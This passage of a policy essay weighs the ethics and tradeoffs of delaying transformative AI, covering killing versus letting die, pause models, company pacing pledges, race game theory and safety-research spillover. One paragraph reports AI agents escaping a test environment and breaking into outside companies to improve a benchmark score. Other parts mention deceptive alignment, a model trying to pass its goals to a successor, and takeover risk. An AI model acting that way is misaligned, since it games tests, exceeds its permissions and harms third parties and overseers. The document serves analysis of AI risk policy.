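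Both judgments fit a simple count of deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths, far fewer than the 700 million during a decade's delay. But in this count, a death from cancer during a pause weighs the same as a death caused by an AI that a company chose to launch. Many philosophers think killing is much harder to justify than letting die. If each death caused by a launch counted ten times as much as a death from waiting, the decade's delay would be worth it. So it matters whether the people who delay AI kill anyone, let people die, or do something in between.

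### Failing to rescue and blocking a rescue

The philosopher Philippa Foot compares two rescues in *Killing and Letting Die*. In the first, you are driving to save five people from the tide and have to leave a sixth person, in danger elsewhere, to die. In the second, the sixth person is trapped on the road, and you can reach the five only by driving over him. Most people think you may drive on in the first case but not in the second, although driving on saves five people and leaves one dead in both. Foot argues that you may sometimes let a fatal sequence of events run its course, but you may not start one, because people's rights against interference are usually stronger than their rights to be helped.

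Regulating AI does not cause the diseases that people die of while they wait. A government that merely refuses to fund AI research fails to save people, but one that forbids companies to do the research stops others from trying to save them, which seems worse.

Jeff McMahan's example of a burning building shows why. A person jumps from the roof after a firefighter has put a net underneath. McMahan thinks that if the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills him, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, the firefighter only lets the jumper die. According to Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, McMahan concludes from such cases that removing a protection counts as letting someone die only if you provided the protection yourself and it either needs your continued effort or isn't working yet.

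A company that shelves its own AI passes this test, since it built the system and the system isn't protecting anyone yet. A government that bans the AI looks more like the enemy, because it didn't build the system. Frances Kamm's work supports the same distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she thinks letting someone die can be easier to justify partly because the victim loses only what he would have had with your help. Patients who die during a ban lose help that would have come from the companies, not the government.

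But transformative AI doesn't exist yet, so a ban is more like stopping a firefighter who is bringing a net than removing one already in place, and no one knows yet whether the net will hold. Some philosophers treat blocking a rescue as a category of its own. Matthew Hanser thinks it is worse than letting someone die if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who blocks the rescue, and otherwise no worse. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place removing a protection between killing and letting die, and think people should give up more to avoid it than to avoid merely failing to help. On either view, a government needs a better reason to ban AI research than to refuse it a grant.

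Delaying AI may be justified even if it blocks a rescue. Suppose a fire engine is on its way to save someone on a roof, and a police officer stops it because its brakes may fail and the street is full of people. The person on the roof may die. But if the brakes were very likely to fail, the driver had no right to carry on, so the officer wrongs that person only if the engine was safe enough to drive. Similarly, Foot says it would be wrong to knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes in order to make a substance that would save many, even if the poisoning were only a side effect. Her example involves certain harm, while launching AI involves a risk, so it doesn't tell us how much risk is too much. That depends partly on whether people have consented to the risk.

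A developer who launched a deadly system couldn't escape blame by pointing out that a rival would have launched one the next day. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin who shoots a man has plainly killed him, even though a second assassin would otherwise have done so.

Some people reject the distinction between killing and letting die. The online essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* mentions the awkward case of someone who advises against a grant that would otherwise have been approved. If blocking aid is as bad as killing, it may be safer never to review grants. McMahan himself, in a passage collected under *doing and allowing*, finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than another person's whole life.

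If killing is no worse than letting die, Barnett's simple count is the right way to compare the deaths. But then anyone who bought a nicer car when they could have paid for a child's malaria treatment would also be as bad as a killer, and Andreessen's accusation would apply to far more people than he presumably intended.

Wording also affects how people judge these cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a treatment plan for a disease expected to kill 600. When one option was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble on saving everyone. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22 percent did. A one-year delay to AI could likewise be described as killing 32 million people, or as AI starting to save 32 million people a year in 2028 instead of 2027. Kamm thinks the right baseline is normally what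 would happen if the agent didn't intervene. For a ban, that means continued research, which supports Barnett's use of the word "harm".

### The comparison with slow drug approval

Drug regulators already hold back treatments that might save people. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a reason to be too cautious. Newspapers write about the victims and blame the agency when it approves a dangerous drug, but the people who die because it delayed a good one go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard".

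In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo tried to calculate how cautious regulators should be. The usual standard allows a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug passes its trial. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in their analysis, they found that allowing a 27.9 percent chance would do the least harm overall. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found that even 2.5 percent was too lax. The critics therefore have a good case about some diseases, but not about drug approval in general.

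The 27.9 percent figure is the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, and doctors can stop prescribing such a drug once they find out. Extinction can't be reversed, so the figure is no guide to how much extinction risk to accept. Delaying AI could also save people by preventing a catastrophe, but no one would be able to identify them, and critics might conclude that the danger was never real.

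An American court has considered whether withholding an experimental drug amounts to blocking a rescue. The Abigail Alliance, a patients' group, claimed that terminally ill people had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed only the first stage of human testing. It cited a rule that makes people liable for intentionally stopping someone from giving another person "necessary" aid. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, rejected the claim, saying that nobody could know a drug was necessary before the trials were finished, since most experimental drugs turn out not to help. Some do harm, such as a heart drug that Pfizer withdrew from a trial of more than 15,000 patients because those taking it were dying at a higher rate than those on a placebo.

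The vote was 8–2, and according to SCOTUSblog the dissenters thought "a right to save one's life" was at stake. They had a point, because for someone with no approved treatment left, an unproven drug may be the only chance of survival, however small.

The court decided only what the Constitution protects, not whether the government treated the patients fairly. But those patients wanted to risk only their own lives. A dying person who wants superintelligence launched is asking to risk everyone else's life too, so their claim is much weaker than a claim to an experimental drug.

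### Does anyone have a right to a cure that doesn't exist yet?

One reply to Barnett is that nobody has a right to the results of research that nobody has done. If a scientist retires a year before she would have discovered a cure for your cancer, she hasn't wronged you, and you can't sue her as you might sue the factory whose chemicals caused the cancer.

This is a good defence of the scientist, but not of a government that forces her to stop. Suppose a stranger offers you a kidney. You have no right to it, and he is free to change his mind. But anyone who locks him in a room on the day of the operation wrongs both of you. Barnett likewise objects that society-wide caution typically requires coercion, and he favours a "presumption of liberty" for people who want to innovate.

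A ban deprives patients of a chance of survival. Suppose a woman has a disease that will certainly kill her without AI. Launching AI now carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone. If everyone survives the launch, there is a 10 percent chance that AI cures her in time. Launching now therefore gives her an 8 percent chance of survival, which a long enough ban would take away. That loss is serious, but smaller than the word "murder" suggests. A healthy 30-year-old may lose nothing overall, because the wait makes the launch safer and she will probably live to see it.

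The government therefore owes the dying woman a justification that it doesn't owe the 30-year-old. It may also owe her other help, just as an officer who stops a fire engine should at least call for another one. It could spend more on research into her disease, for example, or give her easier access to experimental drugs.

Supporters of an early launch owe people a justification too. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so a strict rule against doing harm seems to forbid us to do anything. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when an act raises someone's risk in advance. By that standard, both a ban and an early launch need a special justification, because a ban raises the risk to the very ill and an early launch raises the risk to children.

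### Named patients and unknown victims

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money for the operation of one little girl they have read about, but hardly react to news that a few more people will die because hospitals are underfunded. A patient we can identify seems to have a stronger claim than someone who is only part of a forecast.

A respectable reason to favor the girl is that she will almost certainly die without help, while each person in the forecast faces only a small risk. Some philosophers think we should help those in the greatest danger first. But a name can't matter by itself, because the people who die in the underfunded hospitals will have names too.

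Treating everyone equally regardless of when they need help can lead to harsh conclusions. Moller (2006) examines an argument for delaying aid to people dying of preventable causes. If saving a life gets cheaper over time and donors can invest their money in the meantime, they could save more people later by letting some die now. Few of us could justify this to a dying person, even if we found no mistake in the arithmetic.

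With AI, though, the people who die because of a delay are also mostly unknown. If treatments take years to reach patients, many of these people don't yet have the disease that will kill them, and someone close to death today would probably die with or without the delay. So campaigners for speed who appeal to a particular dying patient should be able to explain how an earlier launch would get a treatment to that patient in time.

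### Can people not yet born complain?

People born after a long delay may grow up poorer and sicker, but it is hard to say that the delay harms them, because without it they might never have been born. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a few months later, they would have had a different child. Parfit asked how many people could truthfully say they would have been born if railways and cars had never been invented.

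Transformative AI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so a girl born in 2070 after a ten-year delay would almost certainly never have existed without it. As long as her life is worth living, the delay hasn't made her worse off, so she seems to have no grounds for complaint. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It doesn't apply to children who are already alive, or to most of those born in the first few months after the decision.

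The same problem affects complaints about haste. If a rushed launch leads to a permanent dictatorship, people born under it a century later wouldn't have existed without the rush either. Unless their lives are worse than never having been born, they can't say the launch made them worse off.

Parfit thought that later generations still matter. He imagined two medical programmes. In one, doctors test pregnant women for a disease that would disable their children, and treat it. In the other, they test women before pregnancy and advise those with the disease to wait two months for it to pass before conceiving. Under either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born healthy instead of disabled. Only cancelling the first would make particular children worse off, because without the second, different children would be born. Parfit still thought the two programmes were equally worthwhile.

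If he was right, we have just as much reason to care how well off people are in 2070 even though delay changes who they are. That counts against delay if it would leave them poorer, and in favour of delay if it would spare them a dictatorship. But it is hard to explain why the second programme matters at all on a person-affecting view that counts only what happens to particular people.

### Why it matters that humanity continues

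Extinction is a different problem, because afterwards nobody is left to be better or worse off. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the greatest difference is between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilization might last for a very long time. That argument will persuade people who already think it is good for more happy lives to exist.

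Samuel Scheffler gives a reason that doesn't depend on this in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks readers to imagine that everyone has become infertile, though nobody dies early. He thinks many people would lose heart, and that much of what they do would seem pointless. A scientist might see little reason to start on a cure for cancer that would take decades to find, and it would be hard to care about building institutions or handing on a tradition. If he is right, much of the value of people's lives today depends on there being later generations. The non-identity problem doesn't weaken this reason, because it requires only that some people come later, whoever they are.

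Scheffler's argument also affects Barnett's suggestion that AIs could carry on civilization after replacing us. A mathematician might be content for AIs to continue her work, but someone who cares about a language, a religion or a family probably wouldn't be content for AIs to carry it on.

The wish for humanity to continue gives people little reason to hurry, since humanity continues whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2060, unless something else destroys it first. But Scheffler doesn't say how many early deaths we should accept to make extinction slightly less likely. A 30-year-old with cancer may care deeply about humanity's future and still not want to give up her only chance of a cure to protect it. If she were healthy, she might willingly give up some of her life expectancy for later generations.

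## What would a delay buy in practice?

A young cancer patient who accepts a later launch gives up some chance of a cure in the hope of a safer system, and she gains nothing if the extra time doesn't make the system safer. Every calculation in favour of delay depends on an assumed rate at which safety work lowers the risk, such as the 10 percent a year in Bostrom's basic example. Nobody has measured that rate.

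People who want to slow down often argue that a delay would give safety researchers time to study models that are now worth studying. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Using them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from how they go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could "greatly reduce" the risk. That is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how large the reduction would be.

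Delay may be worthwhile even if it reduces risk only slightly. Using today's death rate and his estimate of the risk of other catastrophes, Carlsmith calculates that each further year of delay would need to lower the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much future generations count. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that for several years, though maybe not for decades.

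### What a year is worth in Gan's model

Gan models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI, and safety research. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The danger at any moment, measured as a monthly rate of irreversibly losing control of AI, is

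(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard per month and k is the step hazard per unit of progress. These correspond to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state risk and transition risk. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the danger from every later model. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard.

In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a 12-month pause at the start lowers that to 40 percent. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period, so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of 1.386. Each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining later danger. After 12 months, about 36 percent of that danger is left, which lowers H to 0.493. The pause itself adds only 0.018, because the first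 model isn't very dangerous, and the resulting H of 0.511 gives the 40 percent chance.

The result depends almost entirely on the 8.3 percent. The other rows below change how productive safety research is and keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe after a year's pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76 percent |
| Half of Gan's figure | 57 percent |
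| Gan's figure | 40 percent |
| Double Gan's figure | 17 percent |

Gan acknowledges that these inputs are judgments. They come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The proposals suppose, "for the sake of example", that full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of AI takeover and that good regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent. Gan treated the regulation as a 12-month pause and worked backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be to produce that reduction. Because the model assumes that delay makes AI safer, it can't show that this is true, but it can show how much its results depend on the assumption.

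Many people would also start from a lower risk. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median answers of 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent, the same one-year pause would lower it to about 4 percent. That reduction of about six percentage points is much smaller than 35, but still far more than Carlsmith requires.

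Proposals differ somewhat on when to pause. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, when smarter AIs could do much more of the safety work, and Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then wait rests on a similar idea. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is best. If the company stops at the beginning and uses its research computing power for safety for a year, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. Waiting is noticeably better only if safety research becomes more productive on stronger models and much of what researchers learned on weaker ones stops working. With a threefold rise in productivity and half the early knowledge lost, the best pause starts after nine months and leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30. Starting much later is dangerous because three-quarters of the risk from going at full speed comes in the last three months.

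### Limiting the danger and the delay

The AI Futures Project offers the US government four ways to slow its own companies.

- Pause improvements to the most advanced models for a while, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies have to publish.
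- Let companies use only models that are at least nine months old to do AI research.
- Cap the risk each company may take, for instance at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month, as estimated by independent assessors.

The group thinks the risk cap would be the best option if assessors could judge risk well, since it slows companies down only where that makes them safer. A company that caught a model trying to pass the model's goals on to its successor could withdraw it, which would help more than developing the next one slowly. But the assessors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, while companies pressed them for a low number. A government could also use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. Shares of computing power are easier to check than estimates of risk.

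A cap of 1 percent a month also allows a high total risk. If three companies each ran a 1 percent monthly risk for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 42 percent. The AI Futures Project admits that this is enormous by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Governments would probably like to limit the delay as well, so that a rival country can't catch up. Gan asks whether they can promise both a risk cap of about 1.6 percent a month for each company and a maximum delay of 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If all computing power went into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total, which fits within the 30 months available. But if safety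 research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

Under Gan's own policy, "learn-then-replay", the company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows the original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, development then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The policy is guaranteed to work if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

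Customers get no AI services for the first 30 months and lose 13 percent of the services' value over five years. That figure doesn't include people who die because a cure comes later. A version with seven and a half months of learning at the start reduces the loss to 4.1 percent and also leaves a risk of 8 percent. A government could rely on this version only if it were sure that safety research was at least as productive as the scenario assumes.

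A government that doesn't know how productive safety research will be has to leave either the length of the delay or the reduction in risk uncertain. If it holds companies to the risk cap and safety research turns out to be half as productive as assumed, the delay grows from 12 months to 25. If it fixes shares of computing power, AI arrives on schedule, but the risk may hardly fall. In the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing, Gan's version of those shares raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the state hazard lasts longer.

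### What the companies have offered

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, asks for the means to slow down but doesn't choose among policies for doing so. Senior executives were among those who signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that the agents that escaped its test environment had broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused work on its most advanced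 models and moved resources towards safety.

In September, Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate the pace of AI and seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman also stressed that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*.

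Amodei became more specific on 30 November. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei's outline for a law suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Also on 30 November, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, with the limits rising as safety measures and human abilities improved. But Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

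These are small steps. On Gan's figures, if every company waited six weeks at the start and continued its usual safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 71 percent. The gain would be smaller if only Anthropic waited. The companies' promises are also voluntary. In September, six of them signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it created no new legal requirements.

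Some critics want a much longer delay. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. If Amodei's claim is wrong, a few extra months would achieve very little.

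### When is a race a prisoner's dilemma?

Companies and countries often say they can't slow down because their rivals won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither rushed. Carlsmith thinks the race to superintelligence may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does.

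In his example, a country believes there is a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60 percent chance if its rival does. If both go slowly, the risk is 10 percent, and the survivors live under a compromise between what the two countries want. Suppose the country values extinction at 0, a future it leads at 1, a future its rival leads at 0.5, and the compromise at 0.75. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The country's expected values are then as follows.

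| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt, so the country should match its rival, whether the rival rushes or goes slowly. With these numbers, going slowly is better if the chance that the rival will also go slowly is above 46 percent.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the country thinks a future led by its rival would be as bad as extinction. Going slowly together is then worth 0.45, less than the 0.50 it gets by rushing alone, while both rushing is worth only 0.25. This happens once the country values a rival-led future at less than about 0.11, so people who describe a rival's victory as the end of everything worth having make cooperation much harder.

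How much the delay reduces the risk also matters. If going slowly lowers the risk only to 30 percent, slowing down makes sense for the country only if it is at least 86 percent sure that its rival will too. If the risk falls only to 40 percent, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma even with the original values. Unproductive safety research therefore makes a delay less useful and an agreement to delay harder to keep.

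Sometimes a country should slow down even if its rival doesn't. Suppose that when both rush, both countries launch their systems, and each system could independently kill everyone. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, and rushing is worth 0.15, compared with 0.20 for going slowly.

All of this assumes that both sides believe in the danger. Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't will rush regardless of what others do, and won't want an agreement. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today. Amodei wants to slow down without losing the American lead, and he supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's plan an attempt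 to hold back China's AI. Still, the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Companies in the same country can also push one another too far, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they share a government that can slow them all at once. Carlsmith is therefore much more hopeful about domestic regulation than about a treaty.

### How a pause can backfire

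Even a pause that governments agree on could make things worse. The most familiar worry is that the work moves elsewhere. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months as researchers find better methods. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years if the leader made no progress, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the computing power might take anywhere from less than a year and a half to nearly four years.

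Progress might slow during a pause, because researchers need a lot of computing power for their experiments, but it might speed up if AIs do the research. Governments can watch data centres and the few companies that make advanced chips, but it is much harder to check whether a rival's scientists are working on better methods. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably hold back dangerous AI for a few years, but that holding it back for decades would be much harder.

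That would be a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to use the time to make people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. He would instead use the time for alignment research done largely by AIs, which could be much faster. But a treaty would then have to let companies keep running powerful models.

A slowdown in one country could still slow others. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies learn from American models by copying their outputs and stealing their methods, so they would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. American companies would lose most of this influence if they lost their lead.

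A second danger, which both Bostrom and the AI Futures Project mention, is a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends and companies use the computing power that has built up. In Gan's model, however, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because companies then move through the later stages faster and spend less time with each dangerous model. This assumes that the danger of each step doesn't depend on how fast companies take it. If people make more mistakes when they hurry, the jump could easily make things worse. Governments could prevent the jump by limiting how much computing power companies use for development after the pause, as Gan's learn-then-replay policy does.

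Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. A domestic regulator can approve AI systems without owning any, as the US aviation regulator certifies planes without building them. No international body is equally neutral. To judge whether an American system is safe, international inspectors might need its most valuable secrets, and the United States would expect some of them to reach China. Governments might avoid this problem by merging their projects or letting one country enforce the rules on everyone else, but either would put a great deal of power in a few hands. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj makes a similar objection to controlling the world's supply of computing power, since whoever ran the controls would be extremely powerful.

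Enforcing a delay could concentrate power, but the usual reply is that racing does too, because the winner could control the world's strongest AI. A slower pace would give other institutions more time to prepare. Governments could also divide oversight among several bodies and set the controls to expire unless renewed. These safeguards would help, but a country strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt might also be strong enough to ignore them.

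Finally, a temporary halt could become permanent. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that governments could prevent it forever, because some will withdraw from any agreement or fail to enforce it. The halt may be more likely to collapse before researchers have finished their work. He is more concerned about rules that require a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among experts before development resumes. If humanity continues to face other dangers during the wait, such a rule could prolong a halt long after it had stopped making people safer. He prefers level-by-level standards, under which officials would keep weighing the risks of waiting and could relax the standards if an unregulated project was about to catch up.

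## Does publishing safety research speed up AI?

Safety research can make AI more powerful as well as safer. The case for a delay assumes that researchers will use the extra time only to make it safer. Customers pay more for an assistant that does what they ask, and the company can spend that money on a bigger model. Research into how a model works may give engineers ideas for a better one. A safety tool that quickly checked whether a model had learned a particular concept could also help researchers improve its training much faster.

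Capability spillover is the extent to which safety research makes AI more powerful or speeds up its arrival. The longest argument about it concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning rewards a system for good results, so someone has to specify what counts as good. This is hard even for a task like cleaning a table, and a badly chosen reward can produce unwanted behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the reward. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

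The researchers, who included Amodei, cited concerns that AI systems might pursue objectives at odds with human values. But they also hoped from the start for some spillover into AI capabilities, writing that removing the need for a well-specified reward would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked answers from the model. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest version this way took less than 2 percent of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. The team concluded that, at least for its customers'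 tasks, improving alignment was a better investment than training bigger models.

RLHF seems mostly to have made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use, since scores on some academic tests fell slightly. That was still worth a lot commercially. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. By January, ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate quoted in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano's defence of the work.

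### Would it have happened anyway?

Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, argued that researchers need basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems. It's difficult to study how a model might mislead human raters before people start rating its outputs. More ambitious proposals, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, need many of the same techniques as RLHF.

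He thought the spillover was small, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and companies would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable. Avoiding RLHF might also have backfired, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up.

Oliver Habryka replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He added that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, which many of the same people had joined. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could easily talk to it, and because few people had noticed how much language models had improved.

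Comparing two OpenAI models comes close to a direct test of how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference was modest, but another participant found the newer generation much better at conversation. The models may also have been trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from RLHF.

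In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became aggressive towards users. One critic took this as evidence of what companies' chatbots would have been like without RLHF, since Microsoft appeared to have relied on supervised training instead. Others replied that Microsoft had probably done that training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

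The episode suggests a good reason to think RLHF mattered, though a single botched product is weak evidence. RLHF may prevent many of a model's worst answers even if it improves the best ones only a little, and those worst answers matter a great deal to a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

### From a few days to sixteen weeks

In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

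The estimates for ChatGPT are larger. Habryka guessed that it added $10 billion to AI investment, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought ChatGPT had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks.

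Speeding up AI by even a few weeks could matter. If AI would immediately prevent half of all deaths, as assumed earlier, bringing it forward by 16 weeks would save about 10 million lives. If a year of safety work lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, losing 16 weeks of that work would lead to about 26 million more deaths in expectation.

The second figure assumes that the lost weeks would have been as useful as any others. Christiano doubts this, because so few people were working to reduce the risks from AI in 2018. If progress speeds up by a week that early, safety researchers lose a week with weak models but can still have as much time with dangerous ones. Amodei's argument that a pause made little sense in 2023 rests on a similar view of when safety research is most productive. But the reasoning fails if the early speed-up also makes the last stage faster, for instance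 by drawing more companies into a race.

Later events give each side some support. Christiano had expected people to realize how good language models were by the release of GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought the realization forward by less than four months. Habryka also worried that ChatGPT would push Microsoft and Google into a race, and companies now give competition as a reason they can't slow down alone.

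RLHF has also become a standard safety measure without solving the hardest problem, deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as not robust against it. Christiano defended RLHF as a step towards better methods, not as a solution to this problem, so its value for safety depends a lot on whether researchers find those methods in time.

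### What interpretability has given model designers

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could speed up AI by showing engineers why a design works. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. If the text has already mentioned "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" appears again, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter".

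*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this finding to improve state space models, a rival to the transformers behind most language models. Transformers rely on attention, which compares each word with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. With state space models, the work only slightly more than doubles, but they were worse at language. On a small task based on induction heads, two state space models scored 36 and 7 percent, while attention scored 100. Fu and colleagues then designed a new layer, H3, to supply the missing abilities, and it also scored 100.

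H3 did well on ordinary text too. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for the better of the older state space models. Adding two attention layers lowered H3's perplexity to 19.6, better than the transformer's, but the same change lowered the older model's to 19.8. The layer inspired by interpretability therefore accounted for only a small part of the gain in the version that beat the transformer.

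When Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), they knew of two new designs that drew on the induction-heads research. Apart from these, they thought that interpreting particular networks had produced very few capability gains. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which is about H3 and a successor, Hyena, Chan added that he knew of no such gain that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model.

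Interpretability's influence didn't end with H3. *Mamba* (2023), a later state space design, used the induction-heads task as a test, and companies including AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Crediting those models to interpretability would be a stretch, since a useful test is a much smaller contribution than a design.

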